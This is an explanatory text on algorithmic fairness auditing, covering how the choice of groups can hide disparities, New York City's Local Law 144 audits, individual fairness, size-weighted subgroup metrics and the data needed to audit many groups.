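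Molina and Loiseau tested their results on 1990 US census data with 2.46 million records, using 12 sets of eight protected attributes. The bounds were loose, but the sum of the single-attribute unfairness values was reasonably close to the true intersectional unfairness on average. The estimate improved when they measured some attributes jointly where there was enough data. The sum failed on artificial data where each intersection of ten attributes had its own random rate. Each single-attribute group averaged over 512 intersections, so its rate was close to one half and the sum was close to zero, however unequal the intersections were.

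## How can the choice of groups hide a disparity?

A disparity can also disappear from the max-gap without any change in the classifier's decisions. The evaluator has to choose which categories to use, where to divide age bands, which groups are too small to include, and what to compare each rate with. Each choice can shrink the reported gap, although each can also be made for legitimate reasons.

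### Merging categories

Suppose a tool that screens job applicants produces these invented results.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Gap from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B and C merged | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |

The overall rate is 600/1,200, or 0.50. With three groups, the max-gap is 0.30. If the auditor combines B and C into an "other" category, the max-gap falls to 0, even though the tool still rejects 80% of group B.

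B and C cancel out because one is below the overall rate and the other is equally far above it. Merging can also dilute a disparity. If the auditor merged B with A, the combined rate would be 520/1,100, or 0.473, and the gap would be 0.027, less than a tenth of B's own gap. Merging can never raise the max-gap when the reference is the overall rate, because the merged group's rate is an average of the original groups' rates. Anyone who wants a low max-gap therefore has a reason to prefer broad categories.

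The rates for B and C differ by 0.60, and the standard error of the difference is only about 0.06, so the tool clearly treats the two groups differently. Auditors often merge small groups because a rate measured on more people is less noisy, but that reason doesn't apply to B and C.

### Moving the cut-offs

Age and income are numbers, so the auditor has to divide them into bands. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 400 are under 40, 400 are 40 to 54, and 200 are 55 or over. A tool selects half of the applicants under 55 but only a tenth of those 55 or over, so the overall selection rate is 0.42.

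| Where the auditor divides the ages | Rate for younger group | Rate for older group | Max-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 40 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| At 55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Dividing at 40 hides three-quarters of the gap because it groups the people the tool rejects with twice as many people it treats normally. A cut-off can hide a disparity completely if the tool selects people in the middle of the age range more often than others. For example, if it selects 60% of people in their thirties and forties and 30% of everyone else, dividing at 40 can give two groups with identical selection rates.

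There are many divisions to choose from. If applicants are aged 18 to 67, there are 49 ways to divide them into two bands and 1,176 ways to divide them into three. A developer who tries them all can report whichever looks best. (An opponent who tries them all can report the worst, which may be large only by chance.)

### Dropping groups and changing the comparison

In the example with groups A, B and C, an auditor could decide to ignore any group with less than 10% of the applicants. B and C each have 8.3%, so only A would remain, with a gap of 0. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a metric should never indicate greater fairness merely because someone has dropped data about a group. A max-gap metric fails this test if the auditor is free to remove the worst-treated group from the list. (Multiplying gaps by group shares can have a similar effect on small groups without removing them.)

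Changing the reference rate or the weights has a more limited effect. The max-gap is at least half the max-min difference, whatever the reference rate. The rates of B and C differ by 0.60, so no choice of weights can bring the max-gap below 0.30. But changing the weights can still get a system under a limit, since equal weights cut the bank's largest gap in false positive rates by about 40%.

A comparison between two chosen groups has no such floor. If the tool selected 20% of both group B and another group, D, an auditor who compared only those two would find no difference.

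### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 removes some of these choices and leaves others open. Employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

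DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a category's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected category. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor must calculate the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the intersections of the two. The categories come from a federal reporting form that lists two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, so there are 14 intersections.

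This prevents an auditor from merging Black and Asian applicants, choosing a convenient reference group or reporting only men and women. However, the auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

The rule includes an invented example with 2,571 applicants. These are three of its 14 intersectional categories.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
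|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

In the example, only the ratio for these 17 women, 0.789, is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. They are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor may exclude them. The lowest ratio would then be 0.806, and the example would pass the rule.

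The rule limits the damage by requiring an auditor who excludes a category to justify the exclusion in the published summary and give the category's number of applicants and selection rate. A reader can therefore divide 41.2 by 52.2 to recover the missing ratio, but most readers will probably look only at the ratios the auditor reports.

Excluding a small group can also change the ratios of other groups. Suppose the group with the highest selection rate, 0.80, makes up only 1.9% of the data, and the next two groups have rates of 0.60 and 0.50. Leaving out the small group raises the last group's ratio from 0.63 to 0.83.

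### When is there a good reason to leave a group out?

There is a sound statistical argument for excluding the 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90 instead of 0.789. The 95% Wilson interval for their selection rate runs from about 0.22 to 0.64, so the data can't show whether the tool treats them worse than, the same as or better than white men.

But the 2% rule lets auditors exclude a group based on its share of the data, even though the noise in the group's selection rate depends on how many people are in it. The rule's other example has 168 applicants and includes categories of four people, since four is 2.4% of 168. One person's score can change such a category's rate by 25 percentage points. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could exclude a category of 19,000 people, even though its selection rate would have a margin of error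 of at most 0.7 percentage points.

A minimum number of people therefore makes more sense than a minimum share. For error rates, the minimum should apply to the people in the denominator, such as those with Y = 0. The auditor should choose it before seeing the results and apply it to every group. The summary should still list any excluded group as unresolved. Group B in the first example would not qualify for exclusion. Its selection rate has a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.28, well below the overall rate of 0.50.

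DCWP's rule also allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. But DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the department has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, so auditors have to decide for themselves what is enough.

### What the law's categories miss

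The law doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability, so an audit can comply without revealing how a tool treats women over 60. Broad categories also group together people whom a tool may treat differently. "Asian", for example, includes applicants of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent.

Merging data from several employers in one audit can also hide a disparity. Suppose each of two employers has 100 male and 100 female applicants. At one, the tool selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women, and at the other it does the reverse. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the combined selection rate is 45% for both sexes, so the combined ratio is 1. DCWP permits this pooling even if the employers were hiring for different types of jobs. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data to the pool.

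The ratios leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown, although the auditor has to report how many there are. The rule's first example has 250 such applicants, more than in 10 of the 14 intersectional categories. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 bias audits published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule, depending on how the tools treated people with missing demographic data. They also criticised audits for combining data in opaque ways.

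In an earlier study described by Gerchick and colleagues, Wright and colleagues examined 386 impact ratios in 13 audit reports. They found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but 20% had missing information, primarily for Indigenous groups. An exclusion based on population share is most likely to affect these groups, though the finding doesn't show how much of the missing information resulted from the 2% rule.

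### Is anyone complying?

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, and that companies decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing audit may therefore mean either that the employer broke the law or that it decided the law did not apply, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

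DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". DCWP had received only two complaints about AI hiring tools in the period under review, while the Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential cases of noncompliance among the companies it examined (Hoodline, 2026). DCWP agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

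The law remains in force, and enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described a more aggressive DCWP under a new commissioner and advised companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. But stricter enforcement would mainly produce more audits with the same categories. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and DCWP confirms that it doesn't require employers to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

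### Does individual fairness avoid the problem?

Individual fairness compares pairs of people rather than groups. It requires the difference between two people's scores to be no larger than the distance between them under a chosen measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues proposed it partly because a classifier can satisfy group criteria while treating subgroups badly. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, argued that individual fairness can be gerrymandered too, because someone has to choose which features to compare and how to measure similarity.

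In his clearest example, an extreme one, the features are so detailed that no two people match, as with fingerprints or complete DNA sequences. The distance between two people is 0 if their features are identical and 1 otherwise, so everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else. If scores run from 0 to 1, two people's scores can't differ by more than the distance between them. Every possible classifier therefore satisfies individual fairness, including one that rejects all black women and accepts everybody else.

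This proves that the formal requirement rules nothing out unless something restricts the choice of features and measure, though individual fairness may still be useful with a sensible measure. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure of similarity to be open to public discussion, where one that made everyone completely different from everyone else would be easy to criticise. Max-gap metrics likewise need a restriction on the choice of groups, because a collection whose only group is "everybody" always has a max-gap of 0.

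A more plausible measure could be harder to challenge. Suppose two job applicants have the same qualifications and experience, but one took two years off to care for a child. If the measure ignores career breaks, the distance between them is 0 and they must get the same score. If a break adds 0.4 to the distance, the tool can score the applicant who took time off 0.4 lower and still satisfy individual fairness. Because women take more of these breaks than men, counting them could hide a large disparity between the sexes, yet an employer could present this as a reasonable judgment about experience.

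Räz also considers a version that compares people by their chances of each outcome instead of their features. People with exactly the same chances must get the same predictions. He argues that this is also a weak requirement when the features are detailed, because few people will have exactly the same chances. This objection depends on requiring an exact match. A stricter version could require two loan applicants' scores to differ by no more than their chances of repaying, so applicants with chances of 0.80 and 0.81 could get scores at most 0.01 apart. This version is difficult to apply because nobody knows these chances.

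Even with a fixed measure of similarity, a developer can change the scores in ways that hurt one group more than another. In one of Räz's examples, the developer gives everyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.5 a score of 0.4 and lowers all higher scores by 0.1. No two people's scores move further apart, so individual fairness still holds. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another are spread evenly across that range, and both groups have the same share of people above it. The first group's average score then falls by only 0.02 more than the second's. But if the employer keeps a hiring cut-off of 0.45, 30% of the first group and 10% of the second drop from just above the cut-off to 0.4.

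Räz acknowledges that this works only if the groups' scores have suitable distributions, and that an employer might well move the cut-off along with the scores. He recommends combining individual fairness with group fairness. This would help in the DNA example, because a max-gap metric over intersections of race and sex would show that the classifier rejects all black women.

### Who should choose the groups, and when?

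The simplest safeguard is to fix the groups before anyone sees the results. An auditor who doesn't know the selection rates of B and C can't know that merging them will make the gap disappear. The plan should also fix the cut-offs, the minimum group size, the reference rate and the treatment of people with missing data, since any of these left open could be chosen based on the results.

Specifying the groups in advance gives less protection if the developer writes the plan after testing the tool privately. It also doesn't ensure that the groups are well chosen. If an auditor in good faith plans to divide applicants at age 40, the audit will still miss most of the disparity affecting people over 55.

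Having someone else choose the groups addresses the problem of private testing. Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, who can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The law also leaves the auditor little choice of groups because it uses federal categories. But people with an interest in the result can try to influence a regulator's list too. Gerchick and colleagues describe research by Groves and colleagues, which found that industry lobbying contributed to the law's focus on race and sex rather than other characteristics. Auditors interviewed for that research also worried that the law's room for interpretation would allow cherry-picking.

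A third approach is to take the maximum over a large collection of groups, which makes many of the choices unnecessary. If the collection contains B, C and the two combined, the max-gap is still 0.30, because adding the merged group doesn't remove the others. For ages 18 to 67, an auditor could include all 1,275 unbroken ranges of ages, from single years to the whole span. With a fixed reference rate, their max-gap is at least as large as the one from any set of age bands.

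Kearns and colleagues favoured rich collections of groups because nobody can reliably identify in advance the few subgroups that will matter. But they explained that a collection can't include every possible set of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the "group" of exactly the people it got wrong. They therefore restricted the collection to groups defined by reasonably simple rules about protected attributes.

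Many groups in such a collection would still be too small to give a meaningful rate, so the auditor would again have to decide what to do with them. Someone still has to choose the attributes. If an employer never records disability, no collection built from its records can show how the tool treats disabled applicants.

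## Which groups should count, and how much should small ones weigh?

Counting every possible set of people as a group would prevent anyone from hiding a disparity by leaving a group out, but it would make the metric useless, because every imperfect classifier would fail on the group of people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues compared this to overfitting, the mistake of treating accidents in a dataset as a real pattern.

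Suppose a classifier is wrong about 5% of people. The group containing exactly those people has an error rate of 100%, so its gap from the overall error rate is 95 percentage points. If the classifier improves until it is wrong about only 1% of people, the gap rises to 99 points. The max-gap over every possible group therefore gets worse as the classifier gets better. For a given error rate, it is also the same whether the mistakes fall at random or all fall on black women.

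### No sample is large enough

Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019) proved in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* that no method can reliably estimate this number from a finite sample if every group counts equally, however small it is. Their result covers any "loss", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad the classifier's output is for one person. It therefore applies to error rates, since an error rate is the average of a loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

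The simplest case of their argument compares two populations. In one, the classifier is never wrong, so every gap is 0. In the other, it is wrong about one person in a million, and the group of those people has a gap of almost 1. An auditor who draws 10,000 records from the second population has a 99% chance of seeing no mistakes, in which case the records look like records from the first. Whatever figure the auditor reports will be badly wrong for one of the two populations. A larger sample would solve this case, but for any sample size there is another population whose mistakes are so rare that the sample is likely to miss them.

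The full proof starts with any population whose max-gap is below 0.5 and adds two very rare kinds of people, one with a loss of 0 and one with a loss of 1. The average loss must be at least 0.5 away from one of those values, so the max-gap rises to 0.5 or more, but a sample will probably contain neither kind of person. Because two tiny groups are enough to cause this problem, limiting the number of groups doesn't solve it unless the influence of very small groups is also limited.

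### Restricting groups to simple rules

Kearns and colleagues' first remedy is a structured collection, which contains only groups defined by a fixed type of rule about protected attributes. They give the example of Facebook's hate speech policy. According to a 2017 ProPublica investigation, the policy protected any group defined by a combination of attributes such as race, sex and religious affiliation, including black women.

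The usual measure of a collection's complexity is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of people that the groups can divide in every possible way. For example, the collection of all unbroken age ranges has a VC dimension of 2. For two people aged 30 and 50, there is a range that contains both, one that contains neither, and one for each person alone. Age ranges can't divide three people in every way, because any range that contains the youngest and the oldest also contains the one in the middle.

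A low VC dimension prevents a group from being defined as exactly the people a classifier gets wrong. If a classifier is wrong about 50 people scattered between the ages of 18 and 67, no age range contains those 50 and nobody else. The collection of every possible group always includes one made up of exactly those 50 people, and its VC dimension has no upper limit.

A large collection of groups can have a low VC dimension. Dividing m people in every possible way takes at least 2^m groups, so the 59,048 groups produced by ten binary attributes have a VC dimension of at most 15. There are infinitely many rules that apply a cutoff to a weighted sum of 18 attributes, but their VC dimension is at most 19.

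Kearns and colleagues proved that if the collection of groups has bounded VC dimension and the sample is large enough, the observed figures for all the groups will simultaneously be close to the true ones. But the theorem covers each group's gap multiplied by its share of the population. For a group with a 1% share, an error of 0.002 in that product is an error of 0.2 in the gap. A simple rule can also define a tiny group, such as people aged exactly 97, so restricting the collection to groups with simple definitions doesn't by itself avoid Khani and colleagues' impossibility result.

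### Which rules matter morally?

VC dimension measures how complicated the rules that define the groups are, but not whether the groups matter. "People born in March" is as simple a rule as "women", so someone has to decide which attributes count and how finely to combine them.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives an example in which 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation combine into 2,520 groups. The paper argues that it is unclear when an auditor should stop combining attributes, and that stopping at single attributes has too little moral justification.

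The philosopher Youjin Kong presents this as a dilemma in *Unfairness in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2022). If fairness requires parity among all subgroups, an auditor has to keep dividing them, for example into black women who are working-class, queer and disabled, until only individuals are left. If the auditor stops earlier, a classifier can appear fair across the groups checked while being unfair to smaller groups within them. Kong uses this dilemma in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022) as part of a wider case against equating intersectional fairness with parity among combinations of attributes.

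*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) points out that dividing people into exponentially many subgroups loses the statistical power that comparing groups was supposed to provide. Kearns and colleagues present structured collections of subgroups as a middle ground between a few broad groups and fairness to each individual, but an auditor must still decide how finely to divide the population.

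Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, propose a moral test for which groups should count. A group is relevant if belonging to it is a plausible direct or indirect cause of unequal outcomes or predictions in that setting. In a society that is both racist and sexist, for example, race, gender and combinations of the two are all relevant. They contrast this test with multicalibration, a related fairness criterion that covers every subgroup a computer can identify efficiently. They argue that inequalities between huge numbers of very narrow groups are hard to judge morally.

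Hertweck and colleagues' causal test is good at excluding people born in March, but it is less helpful in deciding how finely to divide the groups that pass. They accept that the groups could become ever narrower, and say that in most cases the people involved must choose one or a few traits to focus on. In their lending example, representatives of the borrowers choose to compare only women and men, which would leave any disparity between racial groups unexamined. Hertweck and colleagues conjecture that the causal test makes gerrymandering harder in practice, but say that counterexamples may exist.

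### Weighting gaps by group size

The second remedy reduces the influence of small groups. Kearns and colleagues require every group in the collection to satisfy

share × gap ≤ γ,

where γ (gamma) is a limit between 0 and 1. This definition remains a reference point for newer work, including that of Němeček and colleagues in 2026.

Multiplying a group's gap by its share of the population makes the result proportional to the number of positive decisions the group misses out on. Suppose one group makes up 1% of a population of 100,000 and has a selection rate 0.30 below the average. Its 1,000 members receive 300 fewer positive decisions than they would at the average rate. Another group makes up 40% of the population and has a rate only 0.02 below the average. Its 40,000 members receive 800 fewer.

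| | Share | Gap | Share × gap | √share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Larger group | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

If γ is 0.005, only the larger group exceeds the limit, although its gap is 15 times smaller. If the overall selection rate is 0.50, a classifier could reject every member of the smaller group and the group would still pass, because its size-weighted gap would be 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, exactly at the limit.

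A group whose share is below γ cannot exceed the limit, because a gap is at most 1. In a country of 100 million people, a γ of 0.005 would not protect any group of fewer than 500,000.

For false positive rates, the share counts only group members with Y = 0. If a group makes up 5% of a bank's applicants and one in ten of its members would default, its share is 0.005. The bank could approve all or none of the group's future defaulters without exceeding the limit.

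An auditor can protect smaller groups by lowering γ, but this also tightens the limit for every other group. Limiting the gap to 5 percentage points for a group with a 1% share requires a γ of 0.0005. A group with a 40% share could then differ from the average by at most 0.125 percentage points.

Khani and colleagues multiply each gap by share^k, where 0 < k ≤ 1, and call the largest result the maximum weighted loss discrepancy. Setting k to 1 gives Kearns and colleagues' weights, and lower values give small groups more influence. The last column of the table shows the scores for k = 1/2, and the smaller group now scores higher. The order reverses at a k of about 0.73. A limit of 0.02 on the scores in the last column would fail the smaller group and pass the larger one.

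A statistical reason to consider k = 1/2 is that √share × gap ranks groups by the strength of the evidence against the classifier. The standard error of a group's rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so this product is roughly proportional to the number of standard errors in the gap. Share × gap instead ranks groups by the number of decisions affected.

Weights also determine what the metric can guarantee if the population changes. Khani and colleagues proved that if a group's share rises to share^k, the average loss rises by no more than the maximum weighted loss discrepancy. With k = 1/2, this bound covers a group that grows from 1% of the population to 10%, but with k = 1 it covers no growth.

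### How share^k makes the maximum estimable

Khani and colleagues proved that the maximum over every possible group becomes estimable with these weights. To get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, an auditor needs at most a constant times

log(1/δ) / ε^(2 + 2/k)

records. The proof treats small and large groups differently. A group with share a can have a score of at most a^k, so groups below some small share cannot affect the maximum much. Larger groups contain enough records for the auditor to measure their gaps well. The best dividing line between the two depends on k and the size of the sample.

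| k | Records needed, up to a constant | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε^−4 | 16 times as many |
| 1/2 | ε^−6 | 64 times as many |
| 1/4 | ε^−10 | 1,024 times as many |

The exponent grows without limit as k approaches 0, which fits the earlier result that equal weights make estimation impossible. But the theorem gives a sufficient number of records, and fewer may be enough. For example, when k = 1, the worst group is everyone whose loss is above the average, and its score is half the average distance between people's losses and the overall average. An auditor can estimate this score with a number of records proportional to ε^−2 rather than ε^−4.

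Estimating the maximum gap also requires finding the group that has it, and even 30 records can form more than a billion groups. Khani and colleagues avoid checking them all by sorting people by loss. For any group size, the group whose average loss is furthest from the overall average consists of either the people with the highest losses or those with the lowest, so the auditor only needs to check groups from the top or bottom of the sorted list.

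Suppose five people have losses of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with an average of 0.4. They can form 31 groups, but only eight need checking: the top one, two, three or four people, and the bottom one, two, three or four. With k = 1/2, the top two have the largest score, √0.4 × 0.45 ≈ 0.28. The calculation takes time proportional to n log n for n records, which is fast even for millions.

The shortcut works because every set of people counts as a group. If groups must be defined by rules about race, sex or age, the people with the highest losses may not form a group, and the search can become very hard.

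The shortcut also means that the metric depends only on how losses are distributed, not on who bears them. If a classifier is wrong about 10% of people, the worst group is the people it misclassified, and with k = 1/2 the score is √0.10 × 0.90 = 0.28. The score would be the same whether the mistakes fell at random or all on one ethnic group. Weighting by size makes the maximum possible to estimate, but it doesn't remove the group of misclassified people from the collection.

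The metric can still guarantee a limit on gaps when an auditor has no demographic data, the setting Khani and colleagues had in mind. With k = 1/2, a score of 0.05 means that any group with a 10% share has a gap of at most 0.16, and any group with a 1% share has a gap of at most 0.50. But when the loss counts mistakes, a score of 0.05 requires an overall error rate of about 0.25%, so few classifiers will achieve it.

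Khani and colleagues also showed that the score for k = 1/2 is at most the square root of the variance of the losses, so reducing the variance tightens the guarantee for every group. In their 2019 experiments on four datasets covering crime, income, credit and reoffending, penalising this variance during training halved it while raising the average loss by only 2–3%. They proposed a second version for auditors who have demographic data, which averages the losses within each combination of sensitive attributes before computing the variance. This version ignores differences between people in the same combination, but estimating it takes more data as the number of combinations grows.

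### Is it fair to discount small groups?

Intersectional groups tend to be small, and Himmelreich and colleagues write that checking whether a model is fair to them therefore raises moral and methodological challenges as well as statistical ones. Size weighting raises a moral challenge because it holds a classifier to a lower standard for small groups than for large ones. In the example above, the chance of selection falls by 30 percentage points for someone in the smaller group and by 2 for someone in the larger group. The person in the smaller group could reasonably ask why the size of their group makes their complaint less serious.

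One answer is that the larger group's gap affects more decisions, 800 compared with 300. An official who can fix only one problem might have good reason to choose that one. But this argument rests on the moral judgment that the number of people affected matters more than how severely each is affected, and many people want a worst-case metric because they reject that judgment.

Kearns and colleagues defend allowances for both small groups and small gaps as necessary for estimation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* that with limited data there is "no hope" of guaranteeing fairness on all subgroups. They are right about groups with only a few members, and Khani and colleagues' impossibility result supports them.

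However, the statistical argument doesn't justify multiplying by the full share. In an audit sample of 10,000 records, the smaller group in the example has about 100 members and the larger has about 4,000. If selection rates are near 0.50, the smaller group's gap is about six standard errors and the larger group's is only about three. The evidence is stronger for the smaller group, yet share × gap gives it the lower score. In a sample of ten million, the smaller group would have 100,000 members and a standard error of about 0.0016, but the metric would still shrink its gap by the same factor.

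Size weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a sample contains 9,900 people with a selection rate of 0.50 and 100 people from a small group with a rate of 0.20. The small group's size-weighted gap is 0.003. If the auditor samples another 900 members of the group to measure its rate more precisely, and the rate stays at 0.20, the group's share of the sample rises to 9% and its size-weighted gap rises to 0.025. A developer who wants to stay below 0.005 has a reason to avoid collecting the extra data. The auditor can remove this incentive by weighting each group by its share of the population instead of the sample, if those shares are known.

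Small groups get some protection if the classifier treats several of them badly in the same way. Five separate groups, each with a share of 0.01 and a selection rate 0.30 below average, have size-weighted gaps of 0.003, so each passes at γ = 0.005. A group combining all five has a gap of 0.015 and would fail. But this helps only if the collection contains the combined group. A collection of intersections might include "black women over 60" and "disabled men under 30" without including a group that combines them.

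Kim and colleagues use a cutoff instead of a sliding weight. Their training method covers every subgroup with enough records and every group defined by a single attribute, no matter how many other subgroups it leaves out. A group just above the cutoff gets the same full protection as a much larger one. People in a group below the cutoff are protected only as members of larger groups, where disparities can cancel out.

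Another approach is to apply the same standard to every group and consider the amount of evidence separately. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* criticises size weighting because the auditor still has to choose a limit beforehand, and replaces it with statistical tests that take each group's size into account.

A uniform standard removes the explicit discount on small groups, but the auditor still has to decide how to treat a group with too few records to show whether the classifier meets the standard. If the auditor presumes that a classifier is fair until the data show otherwise, the smallest groups again get the least protection, because they rarely have enough records to establish a violation. If the auditor presumes that it is unfair until the data show otherwise, almost any classifier will fail once one of the groups has only five people.

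## How does the data needed grow with the number of groups?

A few hundred records are enough to reveal a sizeable gap between two large groups. With a thousand groups, estimating each group's actual rate can take about a thousand times as many records as estimating only its size-weighted gap.

### Two groups

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the difference between two groups' selection rates to within ε and has data on m people from each group. The standard error of the difference is at most √(1/(2m)), so the 95% margin of error is at most ε once m reaches about 1.92/ε². That is 192 people per group for ε = 0.1 and 19,200 for ε = 0.01. This growth is called "order 1/ε²", meaning a constant times 1/ε². Monteiro Paes and colleagues get the same order from Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution but gives a larger constant, so it would require 1,000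 people per group for ε = 0.1.

These numbers are per group. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) also counts data this way, treating the minimum number of records from each group as the natural measure for a two-group audit. Extra records from one group can't make up for a shortage in the other. If the auditor samples at random from the whole population, getting 192 records from a group with a 1% share takes about 19,200 records in total.

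### Two answers for many groups

Kearns and colleagues wrote that order d/ε² records are enough to estimate figures for 2^d groups, and that the number of groups is therefore "not a large obstacle" statistically. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that auditing |G| groups takes at least order |G|/ε² records. For ten binary attributes and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 1,000 and |G|/ε² is 102,400. For twenty attributes and the same ε, they are 2,000 and about 105 million.

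Both results are correct, but they concern different quantities. Suppose a group has 100 members in a population of 100,000, and the classifier selects 30 of them. The group's selection rate is 0.30. Its joint share, the fraction of the whole population that is both in the group and selected, is 0.0003. Kearns and colleagues' result covers joint shares, which determine size-weighted gaps (a group's gap times its share of the population):

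share × gap = |joint share − share × overall selection rate|.

Every record helps estimate every group's joint share, because a person outside the group counts as a "no", but only a group's own records help estimate its selection rate.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how much this matters. If an auditor measures a fraction on n independent records, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of |G| fractions is off by that much is at most the sum of the individual chances, a step known as the union bound. To keep the total below δ, the auditor needs

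n = ln(2|G|/δ) / (2ε²).

With 2^d groups, ln|G| is about 0.69d, so the required sample size n grows linearly with the number of attributes, d. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Binary attributes | Groups | Total records for all joint shares | Total records for all selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 220 | 440 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 530 | 540,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 880 | 920 million |

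Both columns come from the same formula. For joint shares it gives the total number of records, and for selection rates it gives the number needed from each group. (The last column assumes equal numbers from every group. A random sample would have to be somewhat larger, because some groups would come up short.)

However, an auditor learns very little from the 530 records in the middle row. If 1,024 groups are equally large, every joint share is between 0 and 0.001, so an auditor with no data could guess 0 for each and be within 0.1. An estimate this rough is informative only about groups with a large share of the population.

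Kearns and colleagues' full theorem replaces the logarithm of the number of groups with the VC dimension of the collection of groups, so it also covers infinite collections. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it requires on the order of (VC dimension of the groups + VC dimension of the classifiers)/ε² records. The classifier term is needed because a training algorithm chooses its classifier after looking at the data, so an auditor checking one fixed classifier can leave that term out.

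Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite this theorem as proof that order |G|/ε² records are enough to estimate the max-gap, but it covers only size-weighted gaps. For unweighted gaps, the union bound gives order |G| × log|G|/ε². The extra logarithm adds fairly little, since going from two groups to a million only quadruples the records needed per group. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) say that directly estimating the largest gap between any two of k groups takes order k/ε² records, times a factor for the confidence level. That leaves out the log k that the union bound adds when all the estimates have to be right at once.

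### Getting from joint shares to rates

An auditor can estimate a group's selection rate by dividing the share of the population that is both in the group and selected by the group's share of the population. If both shares may be off by √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of records, the estimate is uninformative until the group's share is well above √(d/n). That takes on the order of d/share² records, which is a million times d for a group with a 0.1% share.

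This is too pessimistic, because fractions close to 0 vary much less than fractions near one half. In a sample of 50,000, the standard error is 0.0022 for a fraction of 0.5 but only 0.00014 for a fraction of 0.001. An appendix to *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019), a paper about a different problem, uses this fact to prove a sharper result. With high probability, every group's observed rate is within order

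√((d log n)/(records in that group))

of its true rate, for all groups simultaneously. The auditor then needs order d/share records, apart from logarithms, to get a meaningful rate. For the group with a 0.1% share, that is a thousand times d instead of a million times d.

The same appendix shows that some logarithm of n cannot be removed. Suppose there are 10,000 equally large groups, all with a true rate of 0.5, and the auditor draws 10,000 records. No two groups overlap, so the collection's VC dimension is only 1. Even so, about 150 groups will have exactly four records, and in about ten of those the classifier will have selected all four people by chance, giving an observed rate of 1.

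The theorem is more useful for understanding how the data requirement grows than for planning an audit. Its proof uses a constant of 1,000, so in a sample of 50,000, a group needs more than 17,000 records before the guaranteed error falls below 1.

### Why no test can avoid the cost

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' lower bound applies even if the auditor doesn't estimate the max-gap and only runs a threshold test, which decides whether the max-gap is zero or at least ε. Estimating the max-gap to within less than ε/2 can't be easier than this test, because such an estimate would always be enough to decide it. They define the error probability as the average of the chance of declaring a fair classifier unfair and the chance of declaring an unfair one fair. Deciding by coin toss gives an error probability of 50%.

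The proof constructs two populations, each with |G| equally large groups, that are almost impossible to tell apart. In the first, every group has a selection rate of 0.5, so the max-gap is 0. The second is identical except that one group has a rate of 0.5 + ε|G|/(|G| − 1). This increase is slightly larger than ε because it also raises the average, and it makes the group's gap exactly ε.

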